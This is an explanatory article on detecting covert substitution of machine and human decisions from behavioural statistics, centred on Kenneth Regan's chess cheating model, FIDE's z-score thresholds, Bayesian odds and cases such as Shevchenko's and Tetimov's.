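# Detecting hidden humans and hidden machines from behavioural statistics

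## What is covert substitution, and why look for it in behaviour?

Covert substitution means passing off a machine's decisions as a person's, or a person's decisions as a machine's, in whole or in part. Examples include a chess player who takes moves from a phone hidden in the toilet and a company that sells an automated service while its staff do the work by hand. It concerns tournament organisers, examiners, buyers of AI systems and website operators who want human visitors. Researchers have tried to detect it from the statistics of what people and programs do. The fullest public record comes from competitive chess, where the International Chess Federation (FIDE) has an approved statistical test for machine help, with written thresholds, and where several cases have been contested.

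### Machines behind people, people behind machines

Chess players can covertly replace their own moves with those of a chess engine, a program that scores every legal move in a position and plays far better than any human. In the Los Angeles Times' 2022 interview *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong player, says that ordinary code on a smartphone now beats anyone alive, including the world number one, Magnus Carlsen.

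Passing a human off as a machine is older than the computer. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton that first performed in 1770, had a chess master hidden inside it.

Covert substitution requires secrecy. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov sponsored tournaments of "advanced chess", in which people and computers openly played as teams. The same engine moves would be covert substitution if the opponent believed that a person was choosing them alone.

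Partial substitution is probably more worrying than complete substitution, though it is harder to picture. A strong player can choose almost every move unaided and consult the engine only once or twice, at the turning point of the game, and at the top level that can be enough to win. An automated service can likewise handle routine requests and pass the awkward ones to an employee. In such mixed cases, "was it a human or a machine?" has no single answer. An observer studying a hundred decisions may have ninety-eight genuine ones and two that came from the hidden helper, with nothing to show which are which.

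Cheating at chess is broader than covert substitution. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) also cover match-fixing, false identity and advice from a coach or spectator. A grandmaster who whispers a move to a friend breaks the rules without using a machine, and a test for engine-like play may well miss it.

### Direct and behavioural evidence

Direct evidence concerns the act of substitution itself, such as a phone that an arbiter finds, a confession, or a server record of which program sent a message. Behavioural evidence comes from decisions and how they are made, such as the moves, the pauses between them, the path of a cursor or the wording of a text. FIDE's investigators weigh physical and observational evidence together with statistical evidence. Under that scheme, a player's odd trips to the bathroom count as observational evidence. They are behaviour in the everyday sense, but "behavioural"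 here refers to patterns in the decisions.

Behavioural evidence is attractive because it is nearly always available. An online opponent sees little besides moves and clock times. Regan told the Los Angeles Times that a second camera, trained on the player's head and desk, is vital for high-level online events, but that very large open events cannot require one of everyone. The moves, however, stay on file, and anyone can examine them years later. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) reports that many players complain of cheating on online Go servers, but that apart from rare admissions there is no direct evidence, only the gut feeling of strong players.

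The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, as they did for Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster then in the world's top hundred. On 13 October 2024, during the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla, someone found a phone in a toilet with a handwritten request to leave it alone. The chief arbiter had the bathroom locked. Arbiters then saw Shevchenko try the locked door and ignore another, open bathroom, and his first two opponents complained that he kept leaving the board. Within days, he confessed to using the phone during a game.

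The evidence from his moves was much weaker. In FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), the disciplinary panel found that Regan's analysis of the games came nowhere near proving guilt by itself, and that it also fell short of the lower threshold that applies when there is other evidence. One engine gave a figure above that lower threshold, but the newer engines all gave figures below it. The panel added that the results "do not exonerate" him, and it convicted him only of attempted cheating. In August 2025 the appeal chamber, whose ruling FIDE published under the same title, held that the confession was enough to prove actual cheating "despite the lack of statistical evidence". It kept the three-year ban, with one year suspended, and took away his grandmaster title. Without the phone and the confession, the statistics would have given no reason to open a case.

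### Engines, ratings and coin flips

To see why the moves came out as they did, a reader needs some vocabulary, beginning with the Elo rating. This is a number for playing strength, derived from past results, that predicts the score between two players. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by $\Delta$ points, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

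with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 200 points gives about 75%. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, places a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world title at 2800. The engine Stockfish 16 stands at 3544. By the formula, a 2800 player would take between one and two points from a hundred games against it.

The move-matching rate is the share of a player's moves that are the engine's first choice. It depends on what counts as a match, because an engine's first choice often changes as its search goes deeper. Regan entered the field over a dispute of this kind. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager published figures that supposedly showed Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, following the program Fritz 9. Regan tried to reproduce the figures and mostly could not. He told the Los Angeles Times that the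 accusers' tool had a huge bias towards finding cheating. An accuser will find many matches by counting every move that was the engine's first choice at any point in its search. Regan's screening test, the quick first stage of his method, fixes the engine and the length of its search in advance, and by default it counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

How many matches are too many? Regan, in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, a guide for tournament arbiters, starts from a coin. Flip a fair coin 100 times and the expected number of heads is 50. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that, is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. Chess happens to offer a close parallel, since a player rated near 2100 should match Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves in 100. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between what happened and what honest play would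 lead one to expect:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If our 2100 player matches the engine on 65 moves, then $z = (65 - 50)/5 = 3$. Chance alone produces a result that high about once in 750 samples.

The comparison with coin flips is a little rough. In some positions everybody finds the best move because it is the only playable one. Suppose, as Regan does for illustration, that this is true of 20 positions in 100. The player then needs 30 matches among the other 80 to reach 50, and if those are equally hard the standard deviation drops to about 4.3. Unlike coin flips, a player's decisions are also not independent. The screening formula allows broadly for the mix of positions and converts every player's result to the coin's scale, with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, whatever the player's rating. Regan's full test, which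 takes hours of computing per game, calculates separate expectations for each position the player faced.

A test's false positive rate is the probability that it flags someone who did nothing wrong. If organisers flagged everyone with a z-score of 3 or more, they would wrongly flag about 1 in 750 honest players.

The detection rate is the probability that the test flags a real case, and it depends heavily on how much help the cheat took. In the coin model, if the 2100 player copies the engine on 50 of the 100 moves, picked at random, the expected count rises to 75 and the player will almost certainly reach 65. With help on only 10 moves, the expected count is 55 and the chance of reaching 65 is around 2%, so the test would miss most players who cheat this little.

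The base rate, the share of real cases in the population before anyone runs a test, also matters. Regan estimates it at between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 for over-the-board chess (played in person) and about one in 50 online. The same z-score is therefore much stronger grounds for suspicion online than over the board.

### What a z-score measures

FIDE's regulations define the z-score as reflecting the gap between a player's actual performance and the projected fair play of someone with a comparable Elo rating. The score does not identify who chose the moves. The central difficulty with behavioural evidence of any kind is that the statistic measures distance from a model of honest behaviour, so the decision-maker's identity has to be inferred. That inference is only as strong as the grounds for ruling out other causes of the distance.

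Chance alone can produce an extreme score. Regan compares it to golf, where some players will hit holes in one if enough people play over a weekend. In his 2023 screening, a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 on the coin scale, five standard deviations above expectation, which on a perfect bell curve happens about once in 3.5 million tries. The player had scored 4 points out of 9. Regan treats the result as the kind of outlier that will appear in any large enough set of games.

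A wrong baseline is more troubling, because extra data strengthens the false signal. *Pandemic Lag* (2021), a post on the blog that Regan co-wrote, describes official ratings as almost entirely frozen for 15 months, during which young players kept improving. Regan's figures have the expected matching rate rising from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800. If that rise is linear, a player whose true strength is 300 points above the official rating would make nearly 5 extra matches per 100 moves. Over 100 moves this is under one standard deviation, too little to notice. Over 900 moves, perhaps thirty games, it gives an honest player a z-score of about 2.8.

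Legitimate study further blurs the distinction between human and machine moves. Top players use engines at home to find new opening moves and then play them from memory. The rules allow this, even though a machine found the move and the player chose to play it. Starting the count at turn 9 removes some of this preparation, but Regan says that games now routinely run 15 moves before anything new appears.

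A statistical test for cheating can be useful despite some false positives, if their rate is small and known and people treat the test's output as one piece of evidence among others. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* concludes that fully automated detection cannot work, because statistical tests would flag some historic chess games in which cheating was clearly impossible. That conclusion seems too strong, since the old games show only that no such test has a false positive rate of zero.

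The opposite mistake is to read a small distance as a sign of innocence. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) describe assisted players who take help in hard positions but have the same average accuracy and matching rate as honest players. Their simulated cheats leave the best-move z-score exactly unchanged. They propose tracking the order of events within a game, in particular whether accuracy rises just when positions become difficult, and this caught the cheats in simulation. The method assumes that honest players play worse as positions get harder, so it too measures distance from a model, though a more detailed one.

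FIDE uses a legal rule to get from a statistical distance to a conclusion about who chose the moves. Its regulations presume cheating when a player's z-score is above 5.00 in over-the-board play or 4.25 online, and the player has to rebut that presumption in any disciplinary case. The z-score comes from statistics, but FIDE chose to put the burden of proof on the player.

### Why chess, and what is missing elsewhere

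Despite these problems, chess is still about the best place to try. An engine can put a value on every legal move, so an analyst can measure how much worse the chosen move was than the best one, and how tempting the alternatives were. Ratings supply a baseline for each player. Regan trained his model of normal play on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, at steps of 25 points from 1025 to 2825. The games are also public and plentiful. An advertisement alongside ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025) offers access to 6 billion games from the playing site Lichess. With that many games, a modeller can check the arithmetic on people who are not under suspicion. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of Regan's slides, mentions millions of randomised trials to confirm that the scores follow the bell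 curve at all rating levels.

Confessions also occasionally reveal who cheated. Time magazine reported that the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 after being confronted with Regan's data. An accomplice of the French grandmaster Sebastian Feller also confessed, though Feller denied everything. Most fields have even fewer confessions than this, but a handful is still a poor sample for estimating a detection rate, since cheats who never come under suspicion rarely confess.

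Go shares some of these advantages. It has superhuman engines, and a sudden jump in wins exposes a cheat with a long record, but a new account has no record for comparison. Multiple-choice exams share others. Regan notes that the same kind of model applies to them, with the possible answers in place of the legal moves, but a candidate often has no equivalent of an Elo rating.

Outside games and exams, most of the conditions are missing at once. There is no complete list of the emails a person might have written or the routes a visitor might have taken through a website, and no engine to score them. Few people have a public rating for either activity, and private companies hold the logs. A chess cheat gives himself away by playing too well, so to hide it he must play worse and lose part of the advantage he cheated for. But an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions towards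 a goal with little step-by-step human direction) need not be better than a person at filling in a form. An investigator must then rely on how it behaves, such as its timing, cursor path or phrasing, and an operator can often change those with little effect on the task.

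## How does the chess test turn moves into a probability?

Regan's full test uses the engine's values and the player's rating to estimate the probability that an honest player of that strength would pick each legal move. It adds up those probabilities over a set of games and compares the totals with the moves the player made. It is the only method FIDE has approved so far.

### Scaling the engine's values

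A chess engine searches a position in rounds, each deeper than the last, and revises its value for each move after each round. The values are in pawns, so +1.50 means that the player to move is about as well off as someone a pawn and a half ahead. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. In normal play, an engine works out a full value only for the move it prefers. Regan needs values for the other moves too, so he runs the engine in a slower mode that evaluates every reasonable move to the same depth. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, report that this took six to eight hours per processor core for each game.

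The raw gap between a move and the best move is a poor guide to how people choose. Regan and Haworth ran more than 150,000 games through the engine and found that players' average error grows steadily as the position moves away from equality, in either direction. People seem to care less about a fifth of a pawn when they are already winning or losing. The method therefore measures gaps on a scale that shrinks as the advantage grows:

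$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_1} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}$$

$v_1$ is the engine's value for its best move and $v_i$ its value for move $i$, both from the point of view of the player to move. Suppose the best move keeps the game level and another move gives up 0.20 pawns. Then $\delta = \ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$. If the best move instead keeps a two-pawn lead and another move reduces it to 1.80, the loss is still 0.20 pawns, but $\delta = \ln 3 - \ln 2.8 \approx 0.07$, well under half as much.

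### The formula

The model then gives move $i$ the probability

$$p_i = p_1^{\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_\ell = 1$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the engine's first choice, $\ell$ is the number of legal moves, $\delta_i$ is the scaled gap, and $s$ and $c$ are two numbers that describe the player. For a worse move the exponent is greater than 1, and raising a fraction to a higher power makes it smaller. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, only one value of $p_1$ will do, and a computer finds it by trial.

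Regan calls $s$ "sensitivity". It is the gap at which the exponent reaches $e$, about 2.72, so a player with a small $s$ notices small differences. (This is unrelated to the detection rate, which medical statisticians also call sensitivity.) He calls $c$ "consistency". It controls how fast the exponent grows for larger gaps, so a player with a large $c$ makes few serious mistakes. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) associates a small $s$ with Anatoly Karpov, a world champion skilled at exploiting small advantages, and a large $c$ with Mikhail Tal, an earlier champion who thrived in wild positions. The two shared first place at Montreal in 1979. Regan's fit to their games there gives $s = 0.01558$ and $c = 0.30702$ for Karpov, and $s = 0.02623$ and $c = 0.36474$ for Tal.

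Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, whose scaled gaps are 0, 0.05 and 0.20, and put in Karpov's numbers. For B, $0.05/0.01558 \approx 3.21$. Raising that to the power 0.30702 gives 1.43, and $e^{1.43} \approx 4.18$, so $p_B = p_A^{4.18}$. The same steps for C give $p_C = p_A^{8.93}$. The equation to solve is

$$p_A + p_A^{4.18} + p_A^{8.93} = 1$$

and the answer is $p_A \approx 0.71$, which leaves about 0.24 for B and 0.05 for C. With Tal's numbers the probabilities are 0.69, 0.27 and 0.05. Tal is slightly more likely to slip to B, and his larger $c$ starts to count only for bigger mistakes. His exponent overtakes Karpov's at a gap of roughly 0.4.

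The units are easy to get wrong because Regan's papers refer to centipawns, but the printed values of $\delta$ and $s$ are in pawns. Karpov's $s$ is about one and a half centipawns. Entering the gaps in centipawns, as 5 and 20, gives Karpov an almost 99% chance of playing A. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) also has a minus sign inside the exponent. This must be a misprint, since it would make bad moves more likely than good ones, and Regan's other papers have the sign right.

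The same 2012 paper lists $s$ and $c$ for players at each rating level, fitted to games from 2006 to 2009. Putting some of them into the formula gives these probabilities for the three-move position:

| Rating | $s$ | $c$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.502 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 2200 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 53% | 32% | 15% |

An elite grandmaster finds A only about seven percentage points more often than a club player does. A single move like this reveals very little, so the test needs many of them. Karpov's 71% does not mean he was far better than a modern 2700 player, because his $s$ and $c$ come from a newer engine and a later version of the model, which has an extra term that the worked example leaves out. The values of $s$ and $c$ can be interpreted only if the engine and model version that produced them are known.

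Most models of choice make the probability of an inferior option a fixed multiple of $p_1$, while Regan's makes it a power of $p_1$. He found that the usual models badly underestimate how often people play the second-best and third-best moves, and that his underestimates it only slightly. The two approaches differ most when there are several good moves. If the position above had two more moves exactly as good as A, Regan's model would give each of the three 33%, and B would fall from 24% to 1%. With a fixed multiple, B would fall only to about 10%.

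### Fitting the model to players

To find $s$ and $c$ for a rating level, Regan collects games between players near that rating and chooses the values that make the model's predictions match those games. In the basic version, he matches two quantities: the number of moves that agree with the engine and the average scaled gap of the moves played. With two unknowns and two conditions, there is nearly always an exact solution. Repeating this across the rating scale gives a smooth relationship between rating and parameters, which he uses to get $s$ and $c$ from the rating of a player under test.

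A model that gets the totals right can still be badly wrong about particular positions. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a post on Regan's blog, gives an example. The basic model always makes the engine's best move the most likely, although weaker players often choose a move that looks good at first but turns out badly. Regan therefore added a third parameter, $h$ for "heave", which raises the probability of moves that the engine rated highly early in its search. He fitted the larger model to 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, and it reproduced nearly every total he checked, including many he had not deliberately fitted.

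Regan then looked at single moves. In one position that came up in 911 games, Black played a certain rook move 94 times, or about 10% of the time. The new model gave that move a probability of practically zero, while the old one gave it 7.5%. He compares the new model to a box of stopped watches whose frozen times happen to have the same spread as the runners' real times. The averages look fine, but the watches can't show how fast a particular runner was.

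Regan has since constrained the third parameter and uses it to match a third total, the number of moves as good as the engine's first choice. In about 15% of positions, the current model gives some inferior move a higher probability than the engine's choice, which improves its rate of correct predictions by two or three percentage points. *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026) also describes a check, borrowed from medical statistics, that puts the relative error of the probabilities mostly within 5%, which is decent accuracy for a model whose only information about chess is a list of move values.

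### Three totals and one score

Once every move has a probability, the rest is arithmetic about dice. Regan imagines a 1,000-sided die for each position. For the three-move position, 711 faces would show A, 241 would show B and 48 would show C, and an honest player's decision is one roll. Over $T$ positions, the expected number of matches with the engine and its standard deviation are

$$\text{expected} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{1,t}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{1,t}\,(1-p_{1,t})}$$

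In a hundred positions like this one, Karpov should choose A about 71 times, give or take 4.5.

The move-matching test compares that expectation with the number of times the player chose the engine's top-listed move. The equal-top-value test also counts any other move that the engine values exactly as highly. Such ties occur in about 8–10% of positions, and according to *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, an older set of Regan's slides, the equal-top percentage is usually three or four points higher than the move-matching one. Regan and Haworth found that people play the tied move listed first significantly more often. The "heave" term offers an explanation, since the move listed first has usually looked better earlier in the engine's search and probably looks better to people too.

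The average scaled difference test measures how much the player loses through mistakes. The model's expected loss is the average of $\sum_i p_i\delta_i$ over the positions, and a player who loses much less than that gets a high z-score. In the hundred positions above, the expected loss is 0.0216 per move. Someone who plays A 80 times, B 18 times and C twice loses 0.013 per move. That player's z-scores are about 2.0 for move-matching and 1.9 for scaled difference. If the 20 other moves split evenly between B and C, the move-matching score stays at 2.0, but the loss rises to 0.025, which is more than expected, and the scaled-difference score falls to −0.75.

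FIDE's regulations provide for a single overall z-score that combines the three results, but give no formula for it. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* adds two independent scores and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, so 3.5 for move quality and 3.5 for mouse clicks and timing combine to 4.95. Applying this rule to the three chess tests would count much of the same evidence twice, because move-matching and equal-top value give identical results in the nine out of ten positions that have no tie.

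Rolling a separate die for each position also treats a player's decisions as independent, but one good plan can produce several good moves in a row. Similarly, if neighbouring houses tend to flood together, an insurer's expected number of flooded houses stays the same, but the actual number varies more from year to year. Regan compares the moves of a game to houses ten kilometres apart in a line running the length of Japan, where only near neighbours affect each other. To allow for this dependence, he reduces the z-score by 10–15%.

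He settled on that figure through his randomised trials, using sets of 4, 9 and 16 games from the training data. The correction is small near the middle of the curve and large at the extremes. A raw score of 5 drops to between 4.25 and 4.5, and chance produces scores that high 12 to 37 times as often as it produces a 5. All three totals ignore the order of the moves, which Turk and Polson want to use, and the correction does not restore it.

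### Why the quick score is not a verdict

The coin-scale score from the screening stage is called the Raw Outlier Index (ROI). It uses both the player's engine matches and average loss, and Regan prefers at least 100 positions, which usually takes four games. He treats 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red. In his guide for arbiters, he suggests that a complaint about a player with an index under 60 can often be dismissed, and that a tournament leader above 70 warrants the full test.

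The index uses broad averages for players of a given rating and does not account for how difficult their games were. The 2100 player discussed earlier had 65 matches in 100 moves, which gave a z-score of 3. Suppose that 40 of the positions had an obvious best move that such a player finds 95% of the time, and that the chance was 35% in the other 60. The expected number of matches is then $38 + 21 = 59$ and the standard deviation is 3.9. The z-score drops to 1.5, and to 1.3 or 1.4 after the reduction for dependence, which is unremarkable.

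Differences of this size occur in real games. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, calculated how often a player rated 2500 would be expected to match the engine in two collections of high-level games from 2007 and 2008. The expected rate was 50.0% for positions from games between engines and 54.5% for positions from games between teams of people and computers. This gap comes entirely from the positions, and over 100 moves it is nearly one standard deviation. Regan told The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, about a game in which the grandmaster Hans Niemann matched the engine 71% of the time, about ten points above the usual rate for someone of Carlsen's class, but the model's projection for those positions was 69%.

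According to Regan's guide, the most common result of a full test is that the positions turn out to have been more forcing than usual and the score falls, often into the normal range. That seems a good reason to keep the full test separate from the screening stage. Regan has also resisted making the full test quick to run. In 2007 Frederic Friedel of ChessBase told him that people want to push a button and get a number. Regan instead set out to build an automatic screening stage that is not for judgment and a full test that somebody has to run by hand.

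### Intrinsic performance ratings

The full test also produces an intrinsic performance rating (IPR), the Elo rating implied by the quality of the moves, whatever the results of the games. To calculate one, Regan runs the fitting in reverse. He finds the $s$ and $c$ that best describe the games in question. He then applies them to a fixed set of reference positions, taken from the world championship events of 2005 to 2007, and works out the average scaled error (AE) that a player with those parameters would make there. In the 2012 version a straight line turns the result into a rating:

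$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{AE}$$

An average error of 0.0572 gives a rating of about 2690, and one of 0.0883 gives about 2210. Using the same reference set for everyone makes it possible to compare players whose games were quite different.

The error bars come from the positions the player faced, and Regan widens them by a factor of 1.4 because his early tests showed that the theoretical ones were too narrow. They are often very wide. At Montreal, Karpov's IPR was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185, over 18 games each. Karpov had the higher official rating, 2705 to Tal's 2615, but the error bars are too wide for the reversal to mean much. Only 133 of Mongredien's moves in his short 1859 match against Paul Morphy were usable, and his IPR of 1194 has a range from 302 to 2086.

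A very high IPR is weak evidence of a machine. In games 10 to 29 of the 1984 world championship match, nearly all of them draws, Garry Kasparov's IPR was 3042, with a range from 2912 to 3172. No computer of the time could have helped him play like that. Quiet games in which neither side sets many problems produce figures this high, and Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, concedes that IPR may overvalue accuracy relative to the challenge a player creates.

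The weakness is clearer when moves are grouped by thinking time. At the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, players rated 2000 to 2200 had an IPR of 3235 ± 90 on moves they made within ten seconds, but 1235 ± 170 on moves that took them ten to fifteen minutes. This is probably because people move quickly when the right move is obvious to them and stop to think when they are in trouble, and the engine's values capture only part of that difference. An accuser who selected only a club player's fastest moves could therefore make honest play look superhuman. The full test avoids this problem by using every eligible move. However, it can still be misled by games that are easy for people in ways the engine's values do not reflect, and Regan lists a better measure of difficulty as future work.

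### How engines' mistakes differ from people's

The scaling of gaps came from human games, and engines follow it only loosely. Regan and colleagues compared 726,120 positions from human tournaments between 2010 and 2012 with games between engines. People's errors grew sharply as either side's advantage increased, and this pattern appeared with all four engines used for analysis. The playing engines' errors grew much less, and hardly at all when they were ahead.

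One explanation for the larger errors in lopsided positions is perceptual. People judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are looking at, as shoppers do with discounts. Another is that carelessness is rational in a lopsided game, because an error there loses fewer expected points than it would in a close one. If this were the only reason, the low point of the error curve should shift when a player faces a much stronger or weaker opponent, since a balanced position no longer gives equal chances. The low point stayed at an evaluation of zero, which favours the perceptual explanation.

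The researchers also found that, in equally good positions, human players score 2–3% less when it is their turn to move than when it is their opponent's, because whoever moves next has the first chance to blunder. Engines blunder so rarely that the effect almost disappears in their games.

These differences suggest another way to recognise engine help, because someone copying a machine should stay accurate with a big advantage, when honest players get sloppy. This is hard to use on an individual. Regan and colleagues wanted at least 41,000 moves in a sample for a difference of about 2% to count as significant, but a nine-game tournament yields perhaps 200 usable moves per player. A strong human player may need fewer moves to spot an engine. In 2012 Kasparov distinguished five games by 2200-rated masters from five by engines weakened to the same level. The trial was small, but it suggests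 that he could see something a test of move quality cannot detect, since a 2200 player copying an engine set to 2200 level would get an unremarkable z-score.

### Assumptions that can fail

Since late 2020, Regan has made his own rating estimates for young players whose official ratings froze during the pandemic. He adds 15 points a month for most teenagers, 20 for 12- and 13-year-olds and 25 for younger children, with smaller gains for players rated above 2000. In 2024 he reported that the players he adjusts often make up more than half the entrants in large open tournaments. He describes his estimates as rough but more accurate than the official ratings.

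Small errors in these estimates still add up over hundreds of games. Regan guards against this by looking at whole groups. If all the twelve-year-olds at an event score high, the most likely cause is inaccurate ratings, since they are unlikely to all be cheating. This works for an age group but helps less with a child who is improving much faster than the others.

The results depend on the engine and its search depth. Stockfish's values run about 1.5 times larger than those of most other engines, so each engine needs its own fit. The engine also has to be stronger than the players being tested. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the depth they used in 2011, played at a level between 2650 and 2700, below the best players in their data. Whenever one of those players found a better move than the engine did, the method recorded a mistake. Stronger engines have mostly solved this problem,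 and the ratings seem to have changed little as a result. The IPR for the whole Montreal tournament was 2588 with Rybka 3 and 2575 with Stockfish 11. A cheating test is more sensitive to the choice of engine, because it measures agreement with a particular engine, and a cheat may have used a different one. Shevchenko's results, for instance, differed between engines.

Opening preparation is probably the hardest to deal with. Besides the first eight turns, Regan leaves out positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead and any position that players rated 2300 or more have already reached in recorded games. Leaving out the known positions is essential because a handful of them would make an honest player look suspicious. In the position that came up in 911 games, 75% of players chose the engine's favourite move because they knew the theory, while the basic model expected 35%. But the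 filter can't remove a new line that a player has worked out at home with an engine and nobody has played in public. If the player uses that line for ten moves past the end of known theory, in positions where the model expects five matches, all ten will match. The five extra matches are about one standard deviation over 100 moves.

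## How often would such a test accuse an honest player?

If Regan's model is right, about one honest player in 93,500 online, and one in 3.5 million over the board, should score above FIDE's thresholds by chance. A disciplinary panel can't work out from these false positive rates alone how likely it is that a player with a high score is honest. It also needs to know how common cheating is and how often the test catches cheaters, and nobody knows either well.

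### FIDE's thresholds and the standard of proof

FIDE's current rules, which took effect on 18 November 2024, presume cheating when a player scores above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person. Under these rules, a score of 2.50 or more can also support a case that rests on other evidence, such as a phone.

These thresholds predate the 2024 text. They appear in FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022), and FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) lists little beyond changes of wording in the passages on statistics. They seem not to have changed since 2024. An update FIDE (2025) approved in December 2025 dealt with definitions, finances and titles, and the decisions FIDE (2026) has published up to 24 November do not mention thresholds.

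FIDE chose the thresholds to meet a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction", which the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses in disciplinary cases. *Anti Cheating Regulations 2018* (2018), an earlier version of the rules, places it above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. For chess, FIDE and Regan both take it to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence. Regan prefers 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200.

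The FIDE Ethics Commission's *Motivation*, its written reasons for two decisions of April 2017, explains that FIDE must first make a case that would stand if nobody answered it. The burden of proof then passes to the player, and a player who offers no evidence will normally lose. Under the current rules, a high enough z-score alone shifts the burden. The rules do not explain how a player could prove innocence, but the obvious way is to challenge the baseline, for example by showing that an official rating was years out of date.

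Those two decisions were the first in which FIDE's tribunal took statistics into account. One concerned Ivan Tetimov, rated 2158, who led a tournament in Benidorm in 2014 with 8 points from 9 games. Arbiters saw him hold his left thumb over his left ear for the last two hours of his ninth game. He let them inspect his right ear but refused to let them inspect his left. Regan's provisional z-score was 4.71, and the commission brought in an independent mathematician, Mark Watkins, to check Regan's evidence. It banned Tetimov for two years and wrote that without the statistics it might not have been certain enough to convict. A score of 4.71 is below today's threshold for in-person play, so the physical evidence would still matter.

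### From a z-score to the odds of cheating

Bayes' rule combines the three quantities. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the odds that a flagged player cheated are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Regan puts the base rate of cheating in online chess at about one in 50, so about 100,000 of every 5 million players cheat. If the test catches half of them, it flags 50,000 cheats. It also flags about 52 of the 4.9 million honest players. The odds that a flagged player cheated are therefore about 950 to 1.

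In person, if one player in 10,000 cheats, the same detection rate and a threshold of 5.00 give odds of about 170 to 1, or 99.4%, that a flagged player is cheating. This is towards the bottom of FIDE's range. FIDE puts the odds at about 1,000 to 1 online and describes the in-person threshold as "similarly placed". In-person cheating would have to be nearly six times as common as assumed here to give odds of 1,000 to 1.

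The next table shows the odds for other base rates and for a test that catches only a tenth of cheats.

| Base rate | 4.25, half caught | 4.25, a tenth caught | 5.00, half caught | 5.00, a tenth caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 950 to 1 | 190 to 1 | 35,600 to 1 | 7,100 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 470 to 1 | 94 to 1 | 17,600 to 1 | 3,500 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1,750 to 1 | 350 to 1 |
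| 1 in 5,000 | 9 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 350 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 to 1 | about even | 170 to 1 | 35 to 1 |

The detection rate of one half is a guess, and it depends on how people cheat. In the coin model, a 2100 player who copies the engine on 50 of 100 moves scores above 5.00 about 56% of the time, while one who copies only 20 exceeds 5.00 about once in 1,900 attempts. If every in-person cheater copied that little, a score above 5.00 over 100 moves would more likely belong to an honest player, by about 5 to 1. Such cheating is easier to detect over a longer record. A player who copies 80 of 400 moves scores above 5.00 about one time in seven.

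Regan argues in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* that the detection rate doesn't change the odds that a flagged player cheated. He imagines 30,000 online players, where 600 cheat and one of the honest players reaches a z-score of 4. If the test catches every cheat, those odds are 600 to 1. If it catches only a tenth of them, it flags 60, but he thinks the honest player's chance of such a score generally falls to a tenth as well, so the ratio stays the same.

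This seems to be a mistake. Under the bell curve, an honest player's chance of reaching 4 is one in 31,574 even if the test misses some cheats, so the odds should be 60 to 1. Regan would be right if the test understated everybody's deviations, including the honest players', but then its scores would not follow the bell curve. His usual shortcut of dividing the chance frequency by the base rate has the same flaw, because it is correct only if the test catches every cheat.

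The odds in the table are also averages over everyone above the threshold, so they overstate the case against a player who has only just passed it. Suppose that the scores of cheats playing in person centre on 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is roughly what the coin model gives for copying half the moves. The average odds of cheating are still about 170 to 1, but for a score of exactly 5.00 they are about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%.

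The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate of one in 3.5 million is correct. Errors in a few players' baselines can make the true rate much higher. Suppose 1% of honest players are 300 points stronger than the ratings used for them, and the test covers 250 moves. Their scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and roughly one in 4,300 of them will score above 5.00. That small group would produce about eight times as many false positives as all the other honest players together. The odds would fall from 170 to 1 to about 19 to 1, and the z-score alone would not reveal the problem.

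If half of all cheats score above the lower threshold of 2.50, a score above it multiplies the odds of cheating by about 80. Starting from one in 10,000, that leaves the player more than 100 times as likely to be honest as not. If other evidence, such as a phone or a confession, has already made cheating an even bet, the score raises the odds to 80 to 1, or just under 99%. In that case the other evidence has shifted the odds far more than the score has, as it should. Tetimov's 4.71 by itself would raise the odds of cheating from one in 10,000 to about 40 to 1. If his behaviour with the ear made cheating ten times as likely as it is for the average player, the combined odds would be about 400 to 1.

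### Many players, many tests

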